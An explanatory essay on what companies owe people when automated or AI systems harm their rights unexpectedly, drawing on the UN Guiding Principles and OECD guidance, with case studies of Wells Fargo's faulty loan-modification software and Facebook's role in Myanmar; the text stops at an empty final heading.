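# How companies should respond when an AI system violates people's rights in ways nobody anticipated

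## What counts as an unforeseen harm, and what a company owes afterwards

AI systems sometimes violate people's rights in ways their builders or operators did not expect. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Nigeria used a Rapid Response Register to decide who would receive emergency cash. The register applied automated benchmarks, which included owning a mobile phone and having a bank account. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, noted in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that these benchmarks may have excluded people from the programme. Families too poor to own a phone probably needed the money.

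A government ran that register. Companies run systems that make similar choices about who gets a loan, a job interview or an insurance policy, and others that talk with people, recommend what they read or act for them online. Often one company, the developer, builds a system and another, the deployer, puts it to use. The affected people are everyone whose rights the system harmed, including people who never used it. Once a harm is discovered, someone has to stop it, tell the affected people, make up for what they lost, find the cause and change whatever allowed it to happen. People disagree about how much of this a company owes when it did not foresee the harm.

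### Three ways of not seeing a harm coming

An unforeseen harm is one that the people responsible for a system did not expect, whether or not they could have. Suppose a family missed its payment. If the cause was a software fault that no test known at the time would have revealed, the harm was unforeseeable, meaning that nobody using reasonable care and the knowledge of the time could have predicted it. If the designers never asked how many poor households own a phone, although a simple survey would have told them, they overlooked the harm. If a field worker reported that half the families in her district had no phone, and the report got no further than her manager, then somebody did foresee the harm, and the organisation ignored the warning.

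The harm from the tests Nigeria actually used is hard to call unforeseeable, since anyone planning payments to poor households could have asked whether those households had phones and bank accounts. Other cases are harder to judge, because in a large company an overlooked harm and an ignored warning can look alike. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that the expertise a company needs to deal with AI's effects on human rights is often spread across several teams. A warning in one team's files may never reach the person who approves a launch, and whether "the company knew" then depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

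These differences matter a great deal for blame but much less for repair. People judge a company that ignored its own staff more harshly than one that met a fault nobody could have found, and courts often do the same. But the family is short of the same amount of money and goes without food for just as long in every version of the story, so its claim to the missing payments is the same. If someone had given a warning, the family has a stronger claim to an apology and to an account of who disregarded it.

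### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the main international statement of what companies owe to the people they harm. A special representative of the UN Secretary-General developed the 31 principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them that June. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and people who suffer harm should have access to a remedy, meaning whatever makes up for the harm.

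Respecting human rights requires a company to avoid harming them and to address any harm it is involved in. This responsibility covers every internationally recognised right and applies to companies of all sizes, even where the local government neglects its own duties. A company cannot offset a violation by doing good elsewhere. For example, if an AI product leaks a patient's records, its developer must answer to that patient even if the product helps thousands of others.

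Principle 13 is especially important for AI because the United Nations' commentary on it defines a company's "activities" to include "both actions and omissions". A failure to act can therefore count as the company's own conduct, for example when a chatbot gives no warning, a platform leaves up content that it should have removed, or a lender's software never offers help to a customer who qualifies for it. But no company can warn everyone about everything, so a charge of omission needs some account of what the company should have done, which the commentary's definition does not provide. One possible source is the UN's definition of a grievance, under which a person's sense of entitlement may rest on law, a contract, an explicit or implicit promise, customary practice or general notions of fairness.

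The UN also expects companies to look for harm in advance, through a process it calls human rights due diligence. A company assesses its actual and possible effects on people's rights, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action worked and communicates what it did. The process is continuous because the risks change as the business changes.

The Principles do not legally bind companies by themselves. They state that they create no new obligations under international law, and that the responsibility to respect rights is separate from legal liability, which national law largely defines. An affected person cannot sue a company simply for breaching a Principle. Binding duties to pay, or to report an incident, come from statutes, regulators and courts. Governments, investors and complainants can use the Principles as a common standard for judging what a company did.

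### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company should do after a harm depends on how the company was involved. The UN distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, illustrated each with an invented AI company in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

A company causes a harm when its own activities are enough to produce it. In the OECD's example, a company trains a generative model partly on private data that subscribers type into their prompts, without properly informing them, and fails to keep the model from leaking that data in its outputs. The company is causing harm to privacy, largely through what it failed to do, and it has to stop the harm and repair it.

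A company contributes to a harm when its activities combine with someone else's to produce it, or when they help or encourage someone else to cause it. The OECD gives the example of a developer that sells workplace surveillance software able to flag employees who often criticise their employer. A buyer with a record of unlawful union busting uses it to help decide which suspected organisers to dismiss. The developer contributed because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards and the customer's record made harm more likely. Trivial contributions do not count. A company that contributed substantially should stop contributing, repair its share of the harm and use its influence over the other company to reduce any remaining harm.

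The weakest form of involvement is being directly linked to a harm. For example, the developer of a skin-cancer detector might buy labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from sorting graphic pictures. The developer did not cause or contribute to their distress, but its product depends on their work. It should press the supplier to change its practices and, if it has no influence and cannot gain any, consider ending the relationship.

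Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to a harm should provide for remediation or cooperate in it. Remediation is the process of deciding on a remedy and delivering it. A company that is only linked to the harm has no such duty, though it may choose to take part. The OECD asks such a company to use its influence to get the responsible company to repair the harm.

Much therefore depends on the classification, and the company itself is the first to make it. The duty in Principle 22 begins when companies "identify" their own part in a harm. According to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, Spain's national football league faced a fine for allegedly failing to assess data protection risks before biometric identification was introduced in its stadiums. The league contested the fine, claiming that it was not responsible for processing the data. AI supply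 chains make such claims easy, since the developer and the deployer can each say the other is responsible. The Principles do not set up a body to settle these disputes. They rely on courts, ombudspersons and similar bodies, including the National Contact Points, which are government offices that hear complaints about multinational companies.

### Forms of remedy, and a channel for complaints

A remedy can take other forms than money. The OECD lists five, and took the list from OHCHR B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021). B-Tech is the project through which the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Imagine that a company had run Nigeria's register and had wrongly left a family off it:

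- **Restitution** restores what the person had or should have had. The company adds the family to the register and pays the transfers it missed.
- **Compensation** covers other losses that money can measure, such as the interest on a loan that the family took out to buy food.
- **Rehabilitation** is medical, psychological, legal or social help. The company pays for the treatment of a child who fell ill from hunger.
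- **Satisfaction** acknowledges the wrong and restores dignity. The company admits in public that its test was unfair, and apologises.
- **Guarantees of non-repetition** protect people in future. The company drops the phone test or shuts the system down.

A single harm may call for several of these remedies, and for some harms none of them is enough. The aim is to put people where they would have been without the harm, though the OECD adds "where possible". Its example of an irremediable impact is a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user. When a remedy cannot restore what someone lost, the speed of the first response matters most. Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe and those that delay would make irremediable.

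Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join a grievance mechanism, a channel through which affected people can complain, get an answer and seek a remedy. The complaint need not mention human rights, and the channel must not prevent people from going to court. In many cases a direct and empathetic answer from the company will be the quickest way to a remedy, according to OHCHR B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021). A pattern in the complaints can also alert the company to harms it did not foresee by revealing a fault that its tests missed.

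Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective mechanism. The last applies only to mechanisms that companies help run. The examples continue the story of the register.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust it, and nobody can interfere with a fair process | The team that designed the phone test does not judge complaints about it |
| Accessible | People know of it and get help with barriers such as language or cost | A family without a phone can complain in person, in its own language |
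| Predictable | The steps, time frames and possible outcomes are clear | A leaflet promises a first answer within two weeks and lists what the company can offer |
| Equitable | Complainants have fair access to information and advice | The family receives the reason for its exclusion and free help in understanding it |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public hears about results | The company publishes how many complaints it received and upheld |
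| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | A household headed by a woman gets the same settlement as one headed by a man |
| A source of continuous learning | The company uses complaints to prevent further harm | Fifty complaints from one district lead engineers to re-examine the test |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults the people for whom the channel exists | Applicants help to design the complaint process before it opens |

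A poorly designed complaint process may be worse than none. The United Nations warned that such a process can deepen people's grievance by making them feel powerless and disrespected. An online complaint form for the register would have turned away many of the same families again.

### What the UN and the OECD ask of AI companies

Two UN reports from 2025 applied the Principles to AI. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights studied governments and companies that buy and use AI systems without developing them. Its central point about remedy was that people can hardly complain about an AI system if they do not know it affected them, so these governments and companies should notify them before and after using one. It also found that people struggle to document and quantify such harms, and it recommended that states shift the burden of proof from the affected person to the company or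 public authority. Companies can adapt the complaint channels they already have. The Working Group's example is the consulting firm Accenture, whose procedure lets staff and outsiders raise concerns about its use of AI. The Working Group gave no figures on complaints or outcomes, so the example shows that such a channel can exist but provides little evidence of how well it works.

The other report came from the UN Human Rights Office and covered technology companies and the businesses that use their AI. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, it recommended due diligence across a system's whole life, effective grievance mechanisms and real engagement with the people concerned. An earlier report to the UN Human Rights Council, from 2022, went further than the Principles. Citing Principle 22, it said technology companies should engage in remedial action whenever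 harm occurs "in connection with" their activities, products or services. Read literally, that phrase covers companies that are merely linked to a harm, but Principle 22 exempts them.

The OECD's February 2026 guidance is the most detailed of these documents and is also voluntary. It sets out six steps, ending with remediation, which the OECD remarked that other frameworks for managing AI risk treat less fully. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, on behalf of civil society groups, called the guidance a useful resource but criticized it for omitting the wide range of harms AI can do. *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by Petterson, reports a similar complaint from trade unions. A fuller list would help companies with harms they would otherwise overlook, but no list can include unforeseeable harms, so for those companies would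 have to rely mostly on the remediation step.

B-Tech has meanwhile turned to the period before launch, with a toolkit for building human rights into every stage of an AI system's life. It did so, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), because human rights are usually considered only after a system is in use, harm has surfaced and the courts are involved.

### Can a company owe repair for what it could not have known?

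The main objection to Principle 22 is that it is too demanding. A company cannot prevent a harm it cannot foresee, so making it pay looks like a penalty for bad luck. The risk of having to pay might also deter companies from offering useful systems whose failures cannot all be predicted, and a single unforeseen harm could ruin a small firm.

The United Nations says in its commentary that even a company with the best policies and practices may bring about a harm that it "has not foreseen or been able to prevent", and that the company must then engage actively in remediation. It adds that companies should not assume careful due diligence will by itself free them from liability. The commentary gives little argument for this position, but a case for it is not hard to make. If the company does not bear the loss, the affected people will, though they could foresee even less and may never have agreed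 to the system's use. The company chose to run the system, expected to gain from it, and holds the records that can explain what went wrong. Excusing unforeseen harms would also give companies a reason to test less, because they could then truthfully call more harms unforeseen.

This reply works best for restitution, compensation and explanation, which don't imply that anyone was careless. It works less well for fines and other punishments, which the UN also counts as remedies, because they usually presuppose some fault. The OECD partly answers the worry about small firms. It calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement" and adjusts its expectations to a company's size and resources. But that allowance mostly concerns how companies handle risks. Remediation should be proportionate to the harm, which can be large even when the company is small.

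The objection has more force where two companies are involved. In a second version of the OECD's surveillance example, an academic institution obtains the software for a study of productivity and then also monitors its own employees without their informed consent. Nothing about the institution or its stated purpose suggested that it would misuse the software, so the developer did not contribute to the harm. Under Principle 22, the developer owes the employees no remedy, and they must seek one from the institution. Foresight therefore affects who owes a remedy, because it helps determine whether a developer contributed to the harm its customer caused. But a company whose own system caused the harm owes a remedy whether or not it foresaw the harm.

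Even the developer can claim only for a while that it did not foresee the harm. The OECD gives numerous reports of misuse of similar systems as an example of what makes a harm foreseeable, so an incident at one company makes it harder for its competitors to claim ignorance. If the developer learned of the secret monitoring and renewed the institution's licence anyway, the next group of employees could fairly say that the developer had contributed to the harm.

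## Wells Fargo: loan software that wrongly refused help to homeowners

From 2010 to 2018, software at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, wrongly found homeowners ineligible for mortgage changes that might have let them keep their homes. The software used fixed formulas written by people, not machine learning. The case is still relevant to AI because the bank had to find and pay thousands of people harmed by an automated decision, and courts and regulators documented unusually well how it did so. The harm was also a failure to act, since the bank did not offer these customers help they qualified for.

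### The error in the formula

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the US Treasury started the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP), which paid mortgage companies to ease loan terms for struggling homeowners. Wells Fargo joined. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022) that companies in the programme received $1,000 for each permanent modification and had to follow the Treasury's guidelines. Customers who qualified began with a trial modification. Customers the bank refused risked foreclosure, in which the lender sells the home of a borrower who has stopped paying.

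A software tool worked out who qualified, based partly on the attorneys' fees from the foreclosure process. HAMP capped the fees that a bank could count. According to the borrowers who later sued, the tool added the cap to the actual fees instead of applying it as a limit. If the cap was $2,000 and the lawyers had charged $1,500, the tool would use $3,500 instead of $1,500. The bank never billed anyone for the inflated fees, but they made some customers who qualified appear ineligible.

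One of them was Alicia Hernandez, who owned a condominium in New Jersey and fell behind on her loan around 2012 or 2013. The bank refused her a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015. In 2018 it wrote to her that a miscalculation had caused the refusal, and enclosed a cheque for about $15,000. She could hardly have discovered the error herself, because the fee appeared only in the bank's calculation.

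### Why the count kept growing

Wells Fargo disclosed the error in August 2018 in a quarterly report to investors, its *Form 10-Q* (2018). According to the report, an internal review had found the error. The bank counted about 625 customers whom it had wrongly refused a loan modification or failed to offer one, among accounts in foreclosure between April 2010 and October 2015. It had completed a foreclosure in about 400 of those cases.

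Three months later the bank raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures, as Fortune (2018) reported. The new count covered March 2010 to April 2018 and was larger because the bank had widened its review and found related errors in how the tool handled the maximum fee. The October 2015 repair was only partial, and a related error continued until 2018, according to Gibbs Law Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2020).

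The second count was also far too low. In October 2020 federal judge William Alsup approved a settlement for 505 people who had lost their homes. Shortly afterwards the bank identified another 741, bringing the total to 1,246, more than three times the 400 foreclosures in the first disclosure. Alsup's later order does not explain how the bank had missed them. By December 2022 the number of mortgage accounts with wrong outcomes had reached about 3,200, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces consumer finance law.

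The delay made some people impossible to reach. The settlement's administrator sent notices to the 741 people, but 52 could not be delivered. At least 21 of those 52 people appeared to have died, and nobody could locate any next of kin.

### Letters, cheques and lawsuits

In the August 2018 filing, the bank set aside $8 million for customers the error might have affected, an average of $12,800 for each of the 625 it had counted. It sent letters of apology with cheques, usually for between $5,000 and $15,000, and offered free, independent mediation to people who wanted more.

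Gibbs Mura, the law firm that represented the borrowers, criticised these letters in *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit*. It said they typically presented the cheque as a gesture of goodwill and did not make clear that a borrower could bring a lawyer to the mediation. The firm was not neutral, but the court did order the bank to send corrective letters telling borrowers about the lawsuit Hernandez had filed in December 2018 and about their right to have a lawyer in mediation.

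Her lawsuit nearly lost its main claim over whether the contracts required the bank to act, an issue that matters in any case about a failure to act. The borrowers' loan contracts allowed the bank to foreclose on an unpaid loan and, as Alsup first read them, did not require it to offer a modification. That duty came from HAMP and similar programmes. He therefore dismissed the contract claim in June 2019, but he reinstated it that August after the borrowers added evidence that the bank itself regarded a modification as a way to cure a default. The evidence included a letter telling a customer that a modification could help bring his loan up to date. Other courts had rejected similar claims, so the borrowers might still have lost at trial. The bank acknowledged that it should have offered the modifications but denied breaking any law.

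The first settlement was worth $18.5 million. It topped up each person's compensation, including the earlier cheque, to 38% of the unpaid loan balance at the time of the error. Someone who had owed $150,000 and had already received $10,000 would get another $47,000. The formula reduced the payment by 5% for every six months that the person had been behind on the loan, but nobody received less than $14,000. Most of the money went out without a claim form. People could apply separately for compensation for severe emotional distress. The second settlement gave the same terms to the 741 newly found borrowers, one of whom opted out. In that group, 104 people applied for distress payments and received between $11,400 and $34,420 each.

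Another group of more than 1,800 borrowers sued in Ohio over the same software error and settled for $12 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Deal Paying $12 Million for Mortgage Errors Approved* (2022). Their payments ranged from $1,000 to $19,000.

| Payment | Total | Recipients | Average | Average after lawyers' fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum set aside in August 2018 | $8 million | About 625 customers | $12,800 | No fees deducted |
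| First California settlement, 2020 | $18.5 million | 505 people who lost homes | $36,600 | $27,700 |
| Second California settlement, 2022 | $21.9 million | 740 people who lost homes | $29,500 | $24,600 |
| Ohio settlement, 2022 | $12 million | More than 1,800 borrowers | Under $6,700 | Under $5,100 |
| Compensation for the fee error in the CFPB's order, 2022 | $77.2 million | About 3,200 accounts | $24,100 | Not stated |

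The rows overlap, so they should not be added together. The CFPB did not break down the $77.2 million, which may include the settlements. That total was nearly ten times what the bank had first set aside, mainly because the number of accounts had grown fivefold, though the average payment had also almost doubled.

The CFPB's order covered the bank's car loans, deposit accounts and other mortgage failures as well as this error. It put compensation for all the mortgage failures at $195 million or more. The bank also had to pay a $1.7 billion penalty, which was separate from the compensation and went into a government fund. The CFPB barred the bank from making people give up any right in exchange for compensation under the order. People who took part in the class settlements, however, had given up their claims over the refusals and foreclosures, including claims they did not yet know they had.

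### What losing a home costs

The borrowers' expert estimated that the first 505 people had lost at most $50 million, or about $99,000 each. This included the extra cost of renting a similar home and the equity they would have held if they had kept their own. Lost equity alone came to at most $22.9 million, or about $45,000 each. The bank's original average payment of $12,800, part of a plan that Senator Elizabeth Warren called "pathetic", would have covered about 13% of the total loss or 28% of the lost equity.

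The settlement brought people's compensation much closer to these estimates. It paid an average of about $27,700 after lawyers' fees, or nearly $38,000 when added to a typical earlier cheque of $10,000. That is about 38% of the expert's full estimate and a little over 80% of the lost equity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calculated similar shares, 37% and 80%, by counting the whole $18.5 million, including lawyers' fees, but leaving out the earlier cheques.

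These estimates came from one side of a lawsuit, and they were maximums. But they covered only economic losses, not the distress of losing a home.

IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals "Calculation Error" That Affected Customers' Mortgage Loans* (2018) reports that the bank argued there was no clear "cause and effect" between its error and the foreclosures. The argument has some merit, because these customers were already behind on their loans and some would probably have lost their homes even with a modification. Alsup accepted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020) that calculating each person's damages would normally require considering factors such as their ability to pay. But nobody can now find out which borrowers would have kept up their payments, because the bank never gave them the chance. That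 uncertainty is a good reason to pay by formula, but it doesn't justify paying little, since the bank's own mistake created it.

All of this compensation was money. The California settlements were for people whose homes the bank had already sold, so most of them probably could not have gotten their homes back by 2018. An earlier correction could have prevented some of the foreclosures.

### What the bank knew, and when

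In its August 2018 filing, Wells Fargo described a single calculation error that it had corrected in October 2015. But according to the CFPB's findings, the bank became aware of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not hurt borrowers' chances of a modification. The bank then tried to correct the calculation, but in March 2018 it determined that the attempt had failed and that it was still not offering modifications to some customers who should have received them.

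If the CFPB is right, the bank had known for five months that the problem had continued when it told investors, in an August 2018 filing, that it had corrected the error in 2015. There may be an innocent explanation, since the bank did say its review was subject to final validation, and it may have regarded the remaining fault as a separate error. Even so, a customer refused help in 2016 who read that filing would have had no reason to think the error had affected her.

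The harm was therefore unforeseen for only part of the eight years. According to the CFPB, the bank overlooked a mistake in its own formula until late 2013, then knew about the mistake but misjudged its consequences. It could probably have found the mistake earlier by checking a few files by hand against the HAMP rules. The CFPB does not explain how the bank reached its conclusion in 2013, but the bank could have tested it simply by rerunning past refusals with the correct fee and seeing which changed. Hernandez lost her condominium about two years after the bank first noticed the problem.

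Wells Fargo's loan software also had another error of this kind. In 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, found unsafe practices in the bank's handling of mortgages and foreclosures, and the bank agreed to a plan that included complying with HAMP. In 2015 the regulator found that the bank had not met its obligations and stopped it from expanding its mortgage servicing business. A year later the regulator reported that an error in the bank's loan-decision software had miscalculated escrow, the money a lender collects for costs such as property tax, in 76,720 accounts. The error led the bank to wrongly refuse about 184 loan modifications in 2013 and 2014. The bank paid a $70 million penalty.

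The CFPB also found that from July 2013 to September 2018, the bank wrongly identified about 190 borrowers as dead, so it never considered them for a modification. It agreed to pay them about $2.4 million, or some $12,600 each.

At least three separate errors kept Wells Fargo customers from getting loan modifications in overlapping years, and a regulator had penalised the bank for one of them two years before the bank disclosed the attorneys' fee error. Any bank this size will have some faulty software, but that record makes it hard to describe the fee error as an isolated mishap. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings. The Ohio plaintiffs alleged that the bank had failed to audit the software against government requirements, according to HousingWire, but their case was settled without a trial.

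When the CFPB announced its order in 2022, it accused the bank of a "rinse-repeat cycle" of violations (National Mortgage Professional, *'Rinse-Repeat Cycle'*). The bank's chief executive, Charles Scharf, responded that it was "a different company today" (Wells Fargo, 2022). The CFPB acknowledged that the bank had sped up its corrections and payments since 2020.

The order did less to prevent a repeat than its size suggests. The CFPB set specific rules for refunds on car loans, frozen accounts and overdraft fees. For the mortgage software, it relied on a general requirement that the bank address the causes of the harm, and kept the right to ask for evidence that the bank had done so. Under its terms, the order expired by December 2025.

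## Facebook in Myanmar: a recommendation system, a slow response and a refused remedy

Unlike Wells Fargo, which found its error in its own files, Facebook heard about the danger in Myanmar from outsiders. They warned it for five years before the country's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, and the authorities had persecuted them for decades. Soldiers and civilians committed the violence, so the dispute is about what a company owes when its software helps spread other people's hatred. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has admitted it did too little but turned down the refugees' request for money.

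### How ranking by engagement can spread hatred

A social media feed has room for only a few of the posts a user could see, so software ranks them. Ranking by engagement favours posts that draw the most likes, comments and shares. People who react to posts tend to stay longer and see more of the advertisements that earn Facebook its money.

Suppose a platform shows a new post to 1,000 people and then, for every person who reacts, shows it to ten more. If 2% of viewers react to a recipe for fish curry, the second round reaches 200 people and the third 40, and the post soon stops spreading. If 20% react to a false story about a Rohingya plot against Buddhists, the second round reaches 2,000 people and the third 4,000. Real systems are more complicated but have the same feedback. An angry reply also counts as a reaction, so people who object to the story help spread it.

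The recipe and the plot come from the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a US appeals court ruling on a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees. The judges used them to explain the refugees' theory. Under that theory, the author of the hateful post also sees all the reactions and writes more posts like it. Both effects can occur even if the software doesn't favor hateful posts, and the refugees did not allege that it did.

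Some of the company's staff believed that its software worked this way. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) draws on internal documents that the whistle-blower Frances Haugen gave to the US Congress. Company researchers had concluded by 2016 that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, and in 2019 an employee wrote that "the mechanics of our platform are not neutral". But these remarks concern the platform in general and do not show how much the ranking increased the reach of posts about the Rohingya.

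### Five years of warnings

Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011 and, according to the lawsuit, arranged for phone companies to sell handsets with the app already installed. For many people, Facebook became the whole internet. Activists began warning the company about anti-Muslim posts in 2012. They travelled to its California headquarters several times and told staff that the company risked contributing to a genocide.

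In July 2014 a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men in Mandalay of raping a Buddhist girl. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. Around that time, Facebook staff admitted to activists that the company had one Burmese-speaking reviewer for the country, who worked in Dublin.

After the riots, Facebook supported a local campaign against hate speech by releasing stickers that users could attach to hateful posts, with messages such as "Think before you share". An activist who promoted the stickers told Amnesty International that the ranking software counted them as a sign that people were enjoying a post, and so showed the post to more users. Nobody seems to have expected this, but the company could probably have discovered it by testing the stickers on a few posts first.

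Users who complained got little help. A Rohingya teacher said he had reported anti-Rohingya content more than 100 times since 2014 without any result. In June 2017 Victoire Rio, who worked for a technology centre in Myanmar, told visiting Facebook staff that the reporting system was failing in emergencies. The staff replied that reviews took six hours on average. Rio and her colleagues then tested the system and found that Facebook took more than 48 hours to review most posts, if it reviewed them at all.

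Facebook may not have expected violence on the scale of 2017, but it had ample reason to expect some violence. It failed mostly by ignoring warnings, and much of the harm came from its inaction.

### The violence, and the army's hidden pages

On 25 August 2017 an armed Rohingya group attacked police and army posts in Rakhine State. The army responded by attacking Rohingya villages across the north of the state. Soldiers, often helped by local vigilantes, killed thousands of people, raped women and girls, and burned hundreds of villages. More than 80% of the Rohingya in the area fled.

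The army was also campaigning online. The IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines 43 pages from July to December 2017. UN investigators found that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military, and counted 10,485 items containing hate speech. The pages often shared administrators and internet addresses, and sometimes posted the same material within minutes of one another. Most did not appear to be connected to the army, and some covered celebrity news, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*.

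Facebook removed all 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the worst of the violence. It removed six for involvement in human rights violations and the other 37 because the people running them had hidden who they were. Facebook therefore closed most of the network under a rule against deception rather than its long-standing rule against hate speech, which it had seldom enforced in Burmese.

### What the 2018 investigations found

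A separate UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that social media had played a "significant" role in the atrocities and that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective". The mission had itself reported one post to Facebook four times. The post called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly helping the mission's inquiry, and users beneath it were calling for his death. Each time, Facebook answered that the post broke none of its rules. The post came down weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact at the company. Months afterwards, the mission found at least 16 copies still online.

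Facebook also commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility. The assessment concluded that Facebook had not done enough, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. BSR found that people had used Facebook to incite violence and that some posts were linked to offline violence, but cautioned that nobody fully understood how the two were related. The UN mission had also called for an independent and thorough study of that relationship.

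Facebook accepted the main criticism in 2018, admitting that "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using its platform to incite violence. The admission was unusually direct for a large company, but it covered only the failure to control what users did and didn't address whether Facebook's own ranking had made things worse.

### Did Facebook contribute to the harm?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company owes a remedy for a harm it contributed to, but not for one it is only linked to. Amnesty International argues that Meta contributed substantially. It says that Facebook's software helped and encouraged the army by promoting incitement to the people most likely to act on it, and that Meta failed to examine the risks despite repeated warnings. Amnesty also says removing posts could never have been enough, because the ranking kept promoting new ones. Meta acted against only about 2% of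 hate speech on the platform, according to an estimate in an internal document from 2019.

For years the company maintained that it was a neutral platform that malicious people had misused, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). This defense has some merit, because the army planned and carried out the attacks, and the persecution was much older than Facebook. The same ranking software also ran in other countries that did not suffer a genocide. To explain why Myanmar was different, the refugees had to argue in their lawsuit that people there were unusually bad at judging what they read online. Meta told Amnesty that its investments in Myanmar since 2017 "have been significant", but it would not discuss the earlier period because of the lawsuits against it.

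The evidence leaves little doubt that the army ran a covert campaign on Facebook, and that the company had received specific warnings and had far too few people who could read Burmese. No one knows how much the ranking contributed, or how many of the attacks would have happened without Facebook.

Amnesty's conclusion doesn't depend on settling those two points. A company can contribute to a harm without being its main cause, and Facebook's failure to act on warnings and user reports would count against it even if it had shown every post in chronological order. Facebook had brought millions of people onto a service it could barely supervise in their language, and kept it running after the Mandalay riots had shown the danger. These facts make a strong case that Facebook contributed substantially to the harm and should therefore provide a remedy.

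### A million dollars for schools

Rohingya groups in the refugee camps at Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, asked Facebook to fund a $1 million education project. "Facebook cannot remake our lives as before; only we can do that," said Sawyeddollah, a 21-year-old activist, who told Amnesty that they needed education to do it. The company refused on 10 February 2021, saying that "Facebook doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities."

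The refugees asked for about $1.40 for each person who had fled in 2017, a total equal to 0.002% of the company's 2021 profit of $46.7 billion. This would have met only a small part of the need for education funding, since the UN put the cost of Rohingya education in 2022 at $70.5 million and donors had funded 1.6% of that.

Facebook treated the refugees' claim for a remedy as a request for charity, which it would have been free to decline. If it had argued instead that it owed nothing, or that schools were the wrong remedy, the refugees could have replied. It may have feared that paying would look like admitting legal liability. But Wells Fargo paid thousands of borrowers while denying that it had broken any law, and Facebook could have made a similar offer.

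A group of refugees next complained under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, standards that governments ask companies to follow. They filed with Ireland's National Contact Point, which transferred the case to its US counterpart in June 2022. The US office was still considering it that September. These offices can offer mediation but cannot order a company to pay.

### The lawsuits and the genocide judgment

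In December 2021 lawyers for Rohingya refugees sued the company in the United Kingdom and the United States. The US plaintiffs sought at least $150 billion, arguing that Facebook was a defective product and that the company had been negligent. A district court dismissed their case because they had sued too late.

On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for another reason. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Under the court's earlier decisions, recommending a post counts as publishing it, so the immunity covered the ranking software too. The judges assumed the refugees' allegations were true for this decision and did not rule on whether Facebook had contributed to the violence.

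The immunity might not have covered the refugees' allegation that users could post in Burmese but could report posts only through an English interface. In 2025 the same court had allowed a claim about a poor reporting system to go ahead against Twitter. But the refugees' lawyers mentioned the allegation only once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply, so the court treated it as abandoned.

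In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, legal scholar Eric Goldman (2026) says the facts called for a straightforward application of Section 230 immunity. All three judges nevertheless wrote or joined opinions saying that their court had interpreted the immunity too broadly, and two of them would no longer apply it to recommendations at all. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

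The refugees have had more success against Myanmar itself. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. According to the IIMM's summary, it ordered Myanmar to compensate the Rohingya and let them return safely, but left the amount to be decided later. Payment may therefore be years away, and it may never come.

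The judges counted the army's Facebook campaign as part of the evidence that the army intended genocide. But they rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that the posts themselves amounted to direct and public incitement to genocide. Solomon (2026), in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?*, pointed out that the court had no power to judge Meta and that nobody else had yet held the company to account.

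Meta says it cooperates with international investigators, including the IIMM, according to Rohingya Vision's *IIMM announces Myanmar military's spread of anti-Rohingya hate speech*. But Amnesty International noted that critics had earlier accused Facebook of withholding evidence from international tribunals.

### What the company changed, and whether it worked

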